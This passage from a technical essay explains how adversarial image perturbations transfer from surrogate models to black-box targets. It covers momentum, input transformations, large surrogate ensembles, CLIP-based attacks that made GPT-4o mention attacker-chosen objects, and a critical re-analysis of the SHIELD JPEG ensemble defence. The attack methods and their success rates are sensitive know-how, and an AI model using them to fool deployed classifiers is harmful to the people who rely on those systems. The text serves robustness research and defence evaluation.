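Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the surrogate's loss and the target's loss for the same picture. Suppose for simplicity that the perturbation limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change. The attacker takes one step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest, $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_S/\|g_S\|$. The target's loss then rises by about

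$$L_T(x+\delta)-L_T(x)\;\approx\;\delta\cdot g_T\;=\;\varepsilon\,\|g_T\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker steps along $g_T$ itself, for which the cosine is 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box damage that transfers.

If the target's gradient has a norm of 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a white-box attack raises the loss by 5, while a transfer attack whose surrogate gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's raises it by 1.5. If the target gave the correct class a probability of 0.9 before the attack, the white-box attack cuts this to 0.006, so in a ten-class problem another class must have a higher probability. The transfer attack cuts it to 0.2, which may still be the largest of the ten. The target's gradient norm matters as much as the cosine. With the same surrogate and a gradient norm of 30, the transfer attack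 would raise the loss by 4.5.

Under the usual limit on how much each pixel value can change, an FGSM step raises the target's loss where the surrogate's gradient has the same sign as the target's and lowers it where the signs are opposite. If the signs agree on values that carry 65 percent of the total size of the target's gradient and disagree on the other 35 percent, the loss rises by 30 percent of the increase a white-box attacker would achieve.

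Both versions treat the loss as linear, which is reasonable for one short step. The gradients change direction as the image changes, so the cosine between them at the start only roughly predicts the result of a long attack.

### Averaging several surrogates

The same arithmetic shows why attackers use more than one surrogate. Suppose every model's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all models, with squared length 0.2, and a private part, with squared length 0.8. The private parts are independent, so in a space with 150,528 dimensions they are almost exactly perpendicular. The dot product of two models' gradients is therefore 0.2, and so is their cosine, since each gradient has length 1.

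When the attacker averages the gradients of $N$ surrogates, the shared part stays whole, while the private parts partly cancel and leave a squared length of $0.8/N$. The cosine with a new model becomes

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2+0.8/N}}$$

| Surrogates | Cosine with a new model | Rise in loss for a norm of 10 and ε of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
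| 64 | 0.43 | 2.2 |
| no limit | 0.45 | 2.2 |

The cosine never exceeds 0.45 because the target has a private part too, and no number of other models will reveal it.

These numbers are invented, and real networks differ from the illustration in important ways. Most public image classifiers were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the parts of their gradients specific to each network are not independent. Networks in the same family have more in common with each other than with other networks. A network with an unusually large gradient can also dominate the average.

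An experiment from 2016 that Goodfellow reproduces may show that attacks transfer better between models of the same family. It used five standard ImageNet classifiers, three of them ResNets, and computed untargeted attacks on four at a time, then tested them on the fifth. The size of the changes had no fixed limit and was typically about 17/255 per pixel value. The ResNets kept an accuracy of 0, 1 or 2 percent against attacks computed on a set that included the other two ResNets. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no model from the same family in the set, kept 6 and 5 percent. The differences are small, but changes of this size leave little accuracy to compare.

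### Why should the gradients agree at all?

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) started from the same linear approximation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and tested it on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, using models from logistic regression to deep networks. Targets with large gradients were easier to fool, and surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced better attacks.

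They also found that the surrogate's loss should be stable, meaning that retraining the surrogate on different data would change it little. An attack on an unstable, jagged loss tends to settle on a peak that exists only in that model. Simpler and more strongly regularised models have more stable losses, so they usually made better surrogates.

Other evidence on simplicity is mixed. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested attacks on real computer vision services and found that transfer neither rose nor fell steadily with the surrogate's complexity, and that no surrogate architecture was best against every service. The paper measured complexity by the number of layers and parameters, but a deep network can have a smooth loss if its training was well regularised, so this result doesn't directly contradict Demontis and colleagues.

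The same study found that, when the largest change to any value was fixed, perturbations with a greater Euclidean length transferred better. A perturbation made of a few large changes could transfer poorly if its overall length was small. This fits the linear formula, in which the rise in loss is proportional to the length of the step.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that networks whose training had stopped early were stronger surrogates than a network with the target's own architecture and training procedure, which researchers had treated as the worst case for the defender. This may be another case of simpler models having more stable losses. Vivek and colleagues also found that partly trained copies of a network did more damage than the finished network.

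Attacks transfer between models whose gradients align, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces that alignment to the data. Photographs contain faint patterns, which the paper calls non-robust features, that predict the correct label quite well but that a tiny change can reverse. Networks trained on similar data learn the same patterns, so a change that reverses them fools all these networks.

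In their main experiment, they altered pictures slightly so that a network assigned each one to a wrong class, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those classes as labels. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified unaltered test pictures far better than chance, so the tiny changes must have carried information about the classes.

Goodfellow's lecture includes a much simpler case. Two logistic regression models trained on handwritten 3s and 7s learned similar weights, even though they shared no training images. The gradient of such a model with respect to the input image is a multiple of its weights, so the two models' gradients also align.

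### Overlapping adversarial directions

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) approaches the question through geometry. In the earlier example, a step along the target's gradient raised its loss by 5. If a rise of 1 is enough to cause an error, a step of the same length works in any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.2. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/0.2^2 = 25$ such directions can work. In general, the maximum is $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down, where $\alpha$ is the required cosine. A small $\alpha$ is enough to cause an error in a vulnerable model, so it has many such directions, and two vulnerable models are more likely to have some in common.

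They searched for these directions on MNIST with changes of Euclidean length 5. For a pair of fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are closer to modern image classifiers, the averages were 15 and 2. A length of 5 amounts to a typical change of about 46/255 per pixel, so these counts are a poor guide to ImageNet at 4/255. They do show that the overlap can vary widely between pairs of models.

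Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image had to move before each model changed its classification. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the gap between the surrogate's and target's boundaries was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the target had an early form of adversarial training. An attack of length 5 overshoots both boundaries, but one that stops as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake may fall short of the target's. This is why Demontis and colleagues push each example until the surrogate is as confident in its error as the size limit allows.

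Transfer isn't inevitable, though. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier, so an ensemble whose members are deliberately made different might resist transferred attacks.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

An attack can also fit its surrogate too closely. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues measured this with untargeted attacks at 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly. They computed each attack on Inception v3 and tried it on Inception v4. The figures are success rates in percent.

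| Attack on Inception v3 | On Inception v3 itself | On Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| One large step (FGSM) | 72.3 | 28.2 |
| Ten small steps | 100 | 22.8 |
| Ten small steps with momentum | 100 | 48.8 |

The ten-step attack worked better than the one-step attack on the surrogate but worse on the target network. With more steps, an attack can climb towards a peak in the surrogate's loss that the target's loss doesn't have, much as a model can memorise its training data.

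The momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

$$m^{t+1}=\mu\, m^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{t+1})$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values gives every step equal weight, and $\mu$ sets how quickly the weight of old gradients decays. These experiments used $\mu = 1$, so old gradients kept their full weight.

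Suppose the gradient for one red value, after this division, is 3, −1, −1 and 2 over four steps, in some small unit. The ordinary attack moves the value up, down, down and up, so it ends where it began. The running total of the gradients is 3, 2, 1 and 3, so MI-FGSM moves the value up every time. With a step size of 1.6/255, it ends 6.4/255 higher. Momentum therefore favours directions that persist along the whole path over those that depend on the picture's exact position, and persistent directions are more likely to exist in other models.

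Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, found that the cosines between gradients at different steps were close to zero without momentum and much higher once momentum had accumulated. Some of that increase is automatic, because successive running sums contain mostly the same gradients. If a tenth gradient is added to a sum of nine, all unrelated and of equal length, the old and new sums have a cosine of 0.95. The higher transfer rates are therefore better evidence than the cosines that momentum helps.

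Wang and colleagues also point out that the first few steps have little momentum to guide them. They therefore run some trial steps with a larger step size, discard the altered picture, and start the real attack from the original picture, using the gradient accumulated in the trial steps as the initial momentum.

More recent attacks look for a broad region of high loss instead of the highest single point. The target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced, so an image at a narrow peak on the surrogate's surface may miss the corresponding peak on the target's. Some methods search for places where the loss changes little nearby, and others for places where the gradient stays small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* that either kind can settle on a small flat spot surrounded by steep slopes, so they combine the two criteria.

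### Getting more out of one surrogate

An attacker with a single surrogate can imitate an ensemble by varying the image. The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, with a new random choice at each step, so the attack doesn't depend on how the surrogate responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. This is the same averaging as Expectation over Transformation, except that the attacker adds the randomness and the target may have none.

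*Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes each combination of a transformation and the surrogate as a member of an implicit ensemble. But these members all have the same weights, so transforming the image should help less than adding separate models. In the illustration above, suppose that half of the surrogate's private part is the same under every transformation, and that this half has a squared length of 0.4. Averaging over transformations then cannot raise the cosine above 0.26.

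Liu and colleagues also note that attacks in this family often use different numbers of transformed copies, so one attack may outperform another just because it averages over more of them. They compare attacks using equal numbers of copies to separate the effect of the transformation from the effect of extra computation.

Another way to vary the picture is to shift it by a few pixels. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted a change that would work on all shifted copies at once. Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction give 225 copies, which would need 225 gradients per step. They found a shortcut:

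1. The gradient for a shifted copy is the gradient at the shifted picture, moved back by the same number of pixels.
2. A small shift hardly affects the network's loss, so they assume that it hardly affects the gradient either and use the gradient at the original picture every time.
3. The average over all the shifts is then an average of displaced copies of one gradient, which is the same as blurring that gradient.

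The attack becomes

$$x^{t+1}=x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(W*\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right)$$

where $W$ holds the weights of the blur and $*$ stands for convolution, the operation that applies it. If three neighbouring values have gradients of 4, −1 and 4, a blur that weights them equally gives the middle one 2.33, so the attack raises all three instead of lowering the middle one.

The second step of the derivation is doubtful. If a network responded to shifted pictures in the same way, its gradient would shift with the picture. Shifting it back would return the original gradient, and averaging would produce no blur. The experiments support blurring, but they support this explanation for it less well. Dong and colleagues also observe that defended and standard models base their predictions on different regions of the picture. A smooth change may work on defended models because it depends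 less on the fine detail of the surrogate's gradient.

### The 82 percent result

The experiment tested the blur against eight defences, using 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures and untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attacker computed the perturbations on standard models without accounting for the defences. The success rates in percent, averaged over the eight defences, were:

| Attack | One surrogate (Inception v3) | The same, with blur | Four surrogates | The same, with blur |
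|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12 | 25 | 21 | 36 |
| MI-FGSM | 14 | 30 | 46 | 73 |
| DIM with momentum | 20 | 41 | 62 | 82 |

Each component helps, but none alone accounts for the 82 percent average success rate. The choice of surrogate also matters a great deal. With the strongest attack, replacing Inception v3 with Inception-ResNet v2 as the only surrogate raised the average from 41 to 61 percent. Using both models together with Inception v4 and a ResNet as surrogates raised it to 82 percent.

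This result is dated, and the 82 percent figure is weak evidence about recent defended models. Three of the eight defences were networks trained on adversarial examples from other models, three were leading entries in a 2017 competition, and two were transformations studied by Guo and colleagues. The limit of 16/255 is four times the one that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The figure also includes any mistakes that the defences would have made on unaltered pictures.

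### How much do more surrogates help?

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* reports that, with several surrogate models, averaging their logits worked better than averaging their probabilities or losses. Until recently, most researchers used only a handful of surrogates.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64. They took public ImageNet classifiers of many designs as surrogates and tried to make seven other classifiers return a chosen label, such as "cat" or "ship", on 100 pictures at 8/255. The targeted success rate followed a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of surrogates $T$:

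$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C$$

Each doubling of the number of surrogates therefore adds the same number of percentage points. If going from one surrogate to eight adds 20 points, going from eight to 64 adds another 20. The slope $\alpha$ depended on the target's architecture, while $C$ also varied with the chosen label and the attack settings. Results for small ensembles were noisy because they depended heavily on which models were included.

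Their theory concerns a related quantity, the gap in average loss between the attacker's picture and the best possible one. If the surrogates are independent random draws from all possible models, this gap shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, as does the private part in the illustration. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that public models trained on ImageNet are not independent draws, and they treat the theory as motivation for the experiments. The straight line is therefore an empirical finding over the range from 1 to 64. It can't continue indefinitely because success can't exceed 100 percent. For untargeted attacks, they had to lower the limit to 2/255 to see a line, because success otherwise quickly reached the maximum.

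Large ensembles also caused a problem for plain MI-FGSM that had not been apparent in small ones. As Liu and colleagues added surrogates, the averaged gradient shrank almost to zero because the models' gradients pointed in conflicting directions. The attack's success rate still rose, but less than with methods that reduce the conflict. They call the result complete stagnation, which is too strong, because MI-FGSM rescales the gradient and uses only its signs, so a small gradient need not stop it. The researchers' preferred method searches for pictures where the surrogates' losses are flat and their individual optima lie close together, and it also varies the picture's frequency content. In one comparison, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and "car" as the chosen label, it succeeded on 58 to 79 percent of pictures, depending on the target model.

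More surrogates also helped against six defences, including a denoiser and DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model. Liu and colleagues conclude that scaling can break adversarial training as well, but their two adversarially trained targets used methods from 2016 and 2017, so the experiment doesn't support that claim for current methods.

### CLIP models as surrogates

Attackers can now use CLIP models as convenient surrogates, as well as classifiers trained on ImageNet. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The two encoders can then classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of the class names, without training on labelled examples. Many CLIP image encoders are public, and many systems that describe pictures in words contain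 one.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used up to 64 surrogates to compute a universal perturbation, a single change that the attacker adds to every picture. They designed it to make each altered picture's embedding as different as possible from the original's. They tested it at 12/255 on nine CLIP encoders that were not surrogates, using eight image datasets. They measured success as the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80 to 20 percent counts as 75 percent.

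| Surrogates available | Average success over eight datasets, percent | Success on ImageNet, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 31.2 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 56.0 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 62.8 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 63.4 |

From 1 to 16 surrogates, each doubling added about 5 points on average. The next doubling added 4.4 points and the last added 2.0, with almost no gain on ImageNet from the last. This looks more like the levelling off in the illustration than a straight line. The comparison isn't clean, because the larger collections also used more encoders at each step, and success on some datasets was already close to 100 percent. Still, the line found by Liu and colleagues may not hold for every kind of surrogate.

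Computing 64 gradients at every step would be slow, so Huang and colleagues choose a few encoders each time. Their selection rule, taken from the multi-armed bandit problem, favours encoders that the current perturbation fools least, but also gives some priority to those it has rarely tried. With 16 encoders, choosing one per step took 0.3 days on a GPU, compared with 8.0 days for using all of them, and worked nearly as well.

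Variety among the encoders seems to matter more than the measure that guides their selection, although Huang and colleagues credit that measure for their method's success. In their comparison, choosing encoders at random gave 66.9 percent, only 2.3 points below the full method and 18.5 points above a single surrogate.

An individual CLIP encoder is not obviously a better surrogate than an ordinary image classifier. A universal perturbation computed on a group of ordinary classifiers, using an earlier method, reached 50.8 percent on the same nine targets, slightly more than the attack computed on one CLIP encoder. Transfer also depended on architecture. Attacks computed on convolutional encoders did poorly against vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, but attacks computed on transformers carried over to convolutional encoders.

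The perturbations also provide some evidence for shared features. Those made with encoders trained on aerial and satellite images resemble such images, which suggests that the attack picks up regularities from the training data. Liu and colleagues likewise found that their perturbations looked more like the chosen object as they added surrogates.

Liu and colleagues also tried 12 CLIP encoders as surrogates against commercial systems that describe pictures. At 8/255, GPT-4o mentioned the attacker's chosen object in 58 percent of cases when that object was a cat and 22 percent when it was a car. At 16/255, the figures were 99 and 52 percent. Another language model judged whether the description mentioned the object, and a description could count as a success even if it also mentioned what was really in the picture. These rates are therefore not comparable with targeted success rates on a classifier,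 where the target label must replace the correct one.

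## What happens when the attacker knows only part of the ensemble?

Many attackers have more to work with than unrelated surrogates but less than the whole ensemble. One member may be public, or the attacker may know the design but have none of the weights. SHIELD, an ImageNet defence from 2018, is the best-documented case because researchers attacked the same ensemble at four levels of knowledge. Its members all came from one pre-trained model, so the results are also evidence about whether that shared origin helps an attacker.

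### How SHIELD works

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, built the defence around JPEG compression. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily because people hardly notice them, and adversarial changes tend to contain many fine patterns. If the rounding step is 40, a pattern with a strength of 85 becomes 80, and it still becomes 80 after an attacker adds 12. (As with colour-depth reduction, an attacker who allows for the rounding can exploit it.)

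Heavy compression also makes ordinary pictures harder to classify. Das and colleagues therefore took a public ResNet-50 v2 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned four members from it, each on pictures compressed at a different JPEG quality (20, 40, 60 or 80, where 100 is the least compressed). At test time, the defence compresses each block of the picture at one of these qualities, chosen at random, and classifies the picture by a majority vote of the members.

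In the original tests, the attacker had the public ResNet-50 v2 but knew nothing of the defence. Das and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on that network for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the results below, FGSM and its multi-step version, I-FGSM, were limited to changes of 4/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool have no fixed limit and search for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that fools the network. The figures are accuracy in percent.

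| Defence | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | I-FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG at quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG at quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

The paper's abstract claims to eliminate up to 98 percent of gray-box attacks, but that figure is for plain JPEG compression. The full SHIELD ensemble eliminated at most 94 percent. Both figures come from the two attacks that look for the smallest change to the image. These attacks stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so almost any disturbance undoes them, even JPEG compression at quality 100, which barely alters a picture. FGSM is a harder test, and SHIELD lost about 13 points against it.

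Das and colleagues also tried a larger ensemble, in which eight members each voted on eight compressed versions of the image. Under FGSM at 4/255, these 64 votes gave 60.1 percent accuracy, compared with 59.3 percent for SHIELD's four. Accuracy without an attack rose more, from 72.1 to 73.9 percent, so the extra votes gave no protection beyond the usual benefit of combining more predictions.

### A crop that nobody had counted

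Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) re-examined SHIELD, a defence that five of the six had worked on, in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. Cornelius noticed that his adversarial images failed against the public SHIELD code but worked against another implementation with the same weights and random compression.

The public code cropped each picture to its centre before classifying it. Networks often train on such crops, but evaluators normally switch cropping off, and the original attacks had not accounted for the crop. Once Cornelius disabled it, the adversarial images worked.

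The original results therefore measure the combined effect of SHIELD and an extra input transformation, of a kind that Guo and colleagues had proposed as a separate defence. Cornelius and colleagues report that the crop contributed significantly to the measured robustness, but they don't say how much. The undefended network seems to have been tested without the crop, since even the tiny Carlini-Wagner changes cut its accuracy to 10.3 percent. The rows of the table above are therefore probably not directly comparable.

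The new evaluation leaves out the crop, which may be why the ensemble classified only 63.3 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 72.1 percent in the original tests. The new tests used 1,000 pictures, and a sample of that size would normally differ from the full result by only a point or two, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Four levels of knowledge

Cornelius and colleagues used targeted PGD with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The target label for each image was whichever of the 1,000 classes the attacked model assigned the lowest probability.

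Three parts of SHIELD stand in the way of gradients: JPEG's rounding, the random choice of quality, and the vote. In the conference version of their paper, Das and colleagues had argued that BPDA, which ignores the compression when computing gradients, should work only at high JPEG qualities. Cornelius and colleagues avoided this objection by using a smooth approximation of JPEG itself. They dealt with the randomness by averaging over the four qualities and replaced the vote with averaged logits:

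$$\bar{z}(x)=\frac{1}{4\cdot 4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\;\sum_{q\in\{20,40,60,80\}} f\big(\mathrm{JPEG}(x,q);\theta_i\big)$$

Each step of the attack therefore needs 16 network evaluations. Less informed attackers used the same method on the models they had, except the last one in this table, who did not know about the compression.

| Name in the paper | Architecture | Members' weights | Defence and its settings | Models used to compute the attack |
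|---|---|---|---|---|
| TM-White | known | all four | known | the ensemble itself |
| TM-Gray1 | known | some | known | the known members |
| TM-Gray2 | known | none | known | one to four ResNet-50 v2 models trained from scratch on JPEG pictures |
| TM-SHIELD | known | none | unknown | one ResNet-50 v2 outside the ensemble |

The TM-SHIELD attacker is meant to reproduce the original test but doesn't match it perfectly. The original attacker had the exact public network from which all four members came, not just its architecture. Das and colleagues called this attacker "gray-box" in one section and "black-box" in the next. Cornelius and colleagues don't say whether their surrogate was the public network or another one.

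TM-Gray2 is perhaps the most realistic of the four, because many applications use a standard architecture and keep the weights private. Cornelius and colleagues also assume that the attacker will guess the defence, because so few defences are known that the attacker can try them all.

These are the results for the original ensemble, in percent. The last column is the relative fall in accuracy, $(63.3-A)/63.3$, where $A$ is the accuracy under attack and 63.3 is the accuracy without an attack.

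| Attacker's models | Targeted success | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four members | 64.3 | 1.7 | 97 |
| One member | not zero; shown only in a graph | 20.3 | 68 |
| Four of the attacker's own, with the defence known | 0 | 21.4 | 66 |
| Three of the attacker's own | 0 | 23.1 | 64 |
| Two of the attacker's own | 0 | 26.5 | 58 |
| One of the attacker's own | 0 | 30.3 | 52 |
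| One ordinary model, with the defence unknown | 0 | 38.1 | 40 |

An attacker who only wanted to cause errors did about as well with one stolen member of the ensemble as with four surrogates trained from scratch. The stolen member has only one of the four votes, so most of these errors must have come from the attack transferring to the other three members. With a single surrogate, knowing about the compression raised the share of correct answers that the attacker turned into errors from 40 to 52 percent, and three more surrogates added another 14 points.

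Voting itself added very little protection. Against the attacker with four surrogates, the individual members lost 66 to 74 percent of their correct answers, and the ensemble lost 66 percent.

### Why "0 percent success" misleads

Keeping the weights secret did not stop the attack, although one could conclude that it did from the success rates alone. The attacker who knew the design but not the weights turned two thirds of the correct answers into wrong ones, and the attacker who knew only the architecture did so for two fifths. These shares are lower bounds because each image that the attack happened to correct offsets one that it spoiled.

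The zero does mean that the attacker had no control over which wrong answer came out. If the errors had been spread evenly over the other 999 classes, about one in 1,000 would have hit the chosen label by chance. Whether that control matters depends on the application, as in the earlier example of the face-recognition door.

The choice of the least likely class as the target also makes the zero less reassuring. An attacker who can reach the hardest label should find the others easier, so 64.3 percent is a cautious figure for the fully informed attacker. But an attacker who can't get a terrier classified as a fire engine might still get it classified as another breed of dog.

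The accuracy figures may also understate the danger, because the attack was designed to produce one chosen label, and any other errors were a side effect. When Cornelius and colleagues replaced PGD with a targeted single-step attack, it never produced the chosen label either, but it lowered accuracy further. This resembles the earlier results in which multi-step attacks overfitted the surrogate.

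Newer attacks would probably also do better at reaching a chosen label. Cornelius and colleagues expected momentum and query attacks to raise the success rate. Liu, Chen and colleagues later reached the chosen label far more often with large groups of surrogates, but they attacked standard models and used a fixed label instead of the least likely one.

Cornelius and colleagues report no test with random noise of up to 16/255, which would also cause some errors. Part of the fall from 63.3 to 38.1 percent could therefore be due to the size of the perturbation rather than to transfer. The further fall to 21.4 percent is harder to explain this way, since the perturbation limit was the same.

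### Members from one model against members from scratch

Cornelius and colleagues suspected that SHIELD's members were too alike because they all started from the same weights. They trained four new ResNet-50 v2 models from scratch, each on JPEG images of a different quality, and attacked this ensemble in the same way.

| | Members re-trained from one model | Members trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
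| Average cosine between two members' weights | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy without an attack, percent | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| Targeted success with everything known, percent | 64.3 | 48.9 |
| Accuracy with everything known, percent | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Accuracy with only the architecture known, percent | 38.1 | 42.3 |

Against the new ensemble, the targeted success rate of an attacker who knew everything was 15.4 points lower, a drop of about a quarter. An attacker who had only some of the members also reached the chosen label less often. The difference is much too large to be explained by which 1,000 images were sampled. But the experiment used only one trained ensemble of each kind, so we don't know how much the result would vary between training runs.

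The new ensemble was more resistant than the original only to attempts to make it give an answer the attacker had chosen. When the attacker knew everything about the ensembles, both lost 97 percent of their correct answers. When the attacker knew only the architecture, the new ensemble, which was trained from scratch, lost 45 percent and the original lost 40 percent. The new ensemble was still more accurate under attack, but only because it had been more accurate before the attack.

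The paper concludes that less correlated weights make the ensemble more robust. Shared pre-training is a plausible cause of the difference in targeted success, but this reading of the experiment has several problems.

The first problem is the gap of nearly 14 points in ordinary accuracy. The new members were better classifiers, perhaps because of differences in the length or details of their training, or because the original members performed worse without the crop. A better classifier may be harder to push to its least likely class, regardless of its origin. A fair test would compare ensembles of equal accuracy.

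Weight similarity also differs from gradient similarity, and transfer depends on the gradients. For example, suppose a small network has two hidden units. The first multiplies the first input by 2 and has an output weight of 1, and the second multiplies the second input by 1 and has an output weight of 3. A second network with the same units in the opposite order computes the same function, so every attack on one works on the other. Yet the first-layer weights are (2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 0), with a cosine of 0, and the output weights are (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a cosine of 0.6. The measure used by Cornelius and colleagues weights each layer equally, so it would give these equivalent networks a similarity of 0.3.

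Even the 0.42 for the new ensemble is hard to interpret, because networks that start from unrelated random weights should have cosines close to zero in their large layers. The four models may have started from the same random weights, or the measure may include small layers of mostly positive scaling factors, which look alike in any network.

*Ares* (2022), a framework for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, directly compared the loss gradients of a ResNet-18 and a VGG11 and found them similar after both ordinary and adversarial training. The gradients were similar even though the two networks' layers differ too much to align their weights and compute a cosine similarity.

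If the members' gradients did differ in the way the weights suggest, the effect should be strongest for an attacker who knows only one member. Suppose that every pair of members has gradients with the same cosine $c$ and the same length. The gradient of a known member then has a cosine of $c$ with each of the others, while the average gradient of all $N$ members has a cosine with each of them of

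$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}}$$

For four members, lowering $c$ from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces this from 0.84 to 0.63 when the attacker knows all of them, and from 0.6 to 0.2 when the attacker knows only one. An ensemble with less aligned members should therefore keep noticeably more of its accuracy against an attacker who knows only one member. Cornelius and colleagues say only that its accuracy followed a similar trend to the original's.

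### The experiment that is missing

The obvious test of shared pre-training is to train some surrogates and target ensembles from the public ResNet-50 v2 and others from scratch, and to give the attacker none of the target's own weights. If the shared starting point matters, attacks from surrogates that started from ResNet-50 v2 should do unusually well against the ensemble that also started from it, but have no such advantage against the ensemble trained from scratch.

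For attackers who know the defence but have no weights, Cornelius and colleagues report only one of the four combinations, from-scratch surrogates against the re-trained ensemble, where the attack success rate was 0 percent. They report no results for a surrogate re-trained from the same public model, although this is the most promising surrogate and a real attacker could easily build one by downloading that model and repeating the published recipe.

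The original SHIELD tests used the public network as the surrogate, but they don't settle how much an attacker gains from knowing the network that the ensemble's models were all trained from. FGSM made the ensemble misclassify 18 percent of the images it had classified correctly at 4/255, and 33 percent at 8/255. These attacks didn't account for the compression, and they were also disrupted by a crop that wasn't counted as part of the defense, so the figures probably understate the attacker's gain.

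Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, came closer to the missing test, but they tested single models rather than ensembles. They compared how well attacks transferred between networks pre-trained on ImageNet and between networks trained from random weights, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph node tissue. Pre-training could greatly increase transfer, even between different architectures, and the increase was largest where pre-training improved accuracy most.

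This supports the idea that pre-trained models share weaknesses, but SHIELD's case is different. The medical networks learned from a large extra dataset during pre-training. SHIELD's members used ImageNet for both pre-training and later training, so they shared starting weights but gained no extra data, and they were less accurate than the models trained from scratch. The link with accuracy that Bortsova and colleagues found therefore can't explain the SHIELD result.

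Pre-training may affect targeted and untargeted success differently. In attacks on commercial object classifiers, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found that pre-trained surrogates caused fewer errors overall but produced the attacker's chosen label more often. Similarly, in the SHIELD comparison, the shared starting point was associated with more control over the answer but hardly any change in the number of errors. For gender classification on commercial services, however, pre-trained surrogates raised both measured success rates.

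### Secret copies of a known model

A defender who expects attackers to obtain the published model might rely on private variations of it. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposed this for systems such as driver assistance. Each car would make several copies of the factory model, randomly change their weights, retrain them while idle, and classify by majority vote. Starting from the altered factory model made training up to four times faster than starting from scratch.

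Song and colleagues tested attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, with an attacker who knew everything about the factory model. The adversarial examples fooled a new model only 7 to 17 percent of the time, and the resulting wrong label was unpredictable even when the attack had targeted a particular one. Because fooled members can give different wrong labels, they treat disagreement among members as a sign of an attack.

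These rates are far below those against SHIELD, although the attacker again had a model closely related to the target. The choice of attack probably explains much of the difference. Song and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for small changes, while the attacks on SHIELD used the full 16/255. An attacker who knows the scheme can also use it to make private copies of the factory model and attack them all together.

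An experiment on malware detection, rather than image classification, suggests that this would work. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a company that publishes one model and deploys another, trained in the same way but with different random choices. Attacks built on a single such model transferred to the deployed one, but worked less well than direct attacks on the deployed model. When the attacker trained and used several models, the transfer rate approached the success rate of a direct attack. This matches the pattern in TM-Gray2, where each additional surrogate lowered accuracy further.

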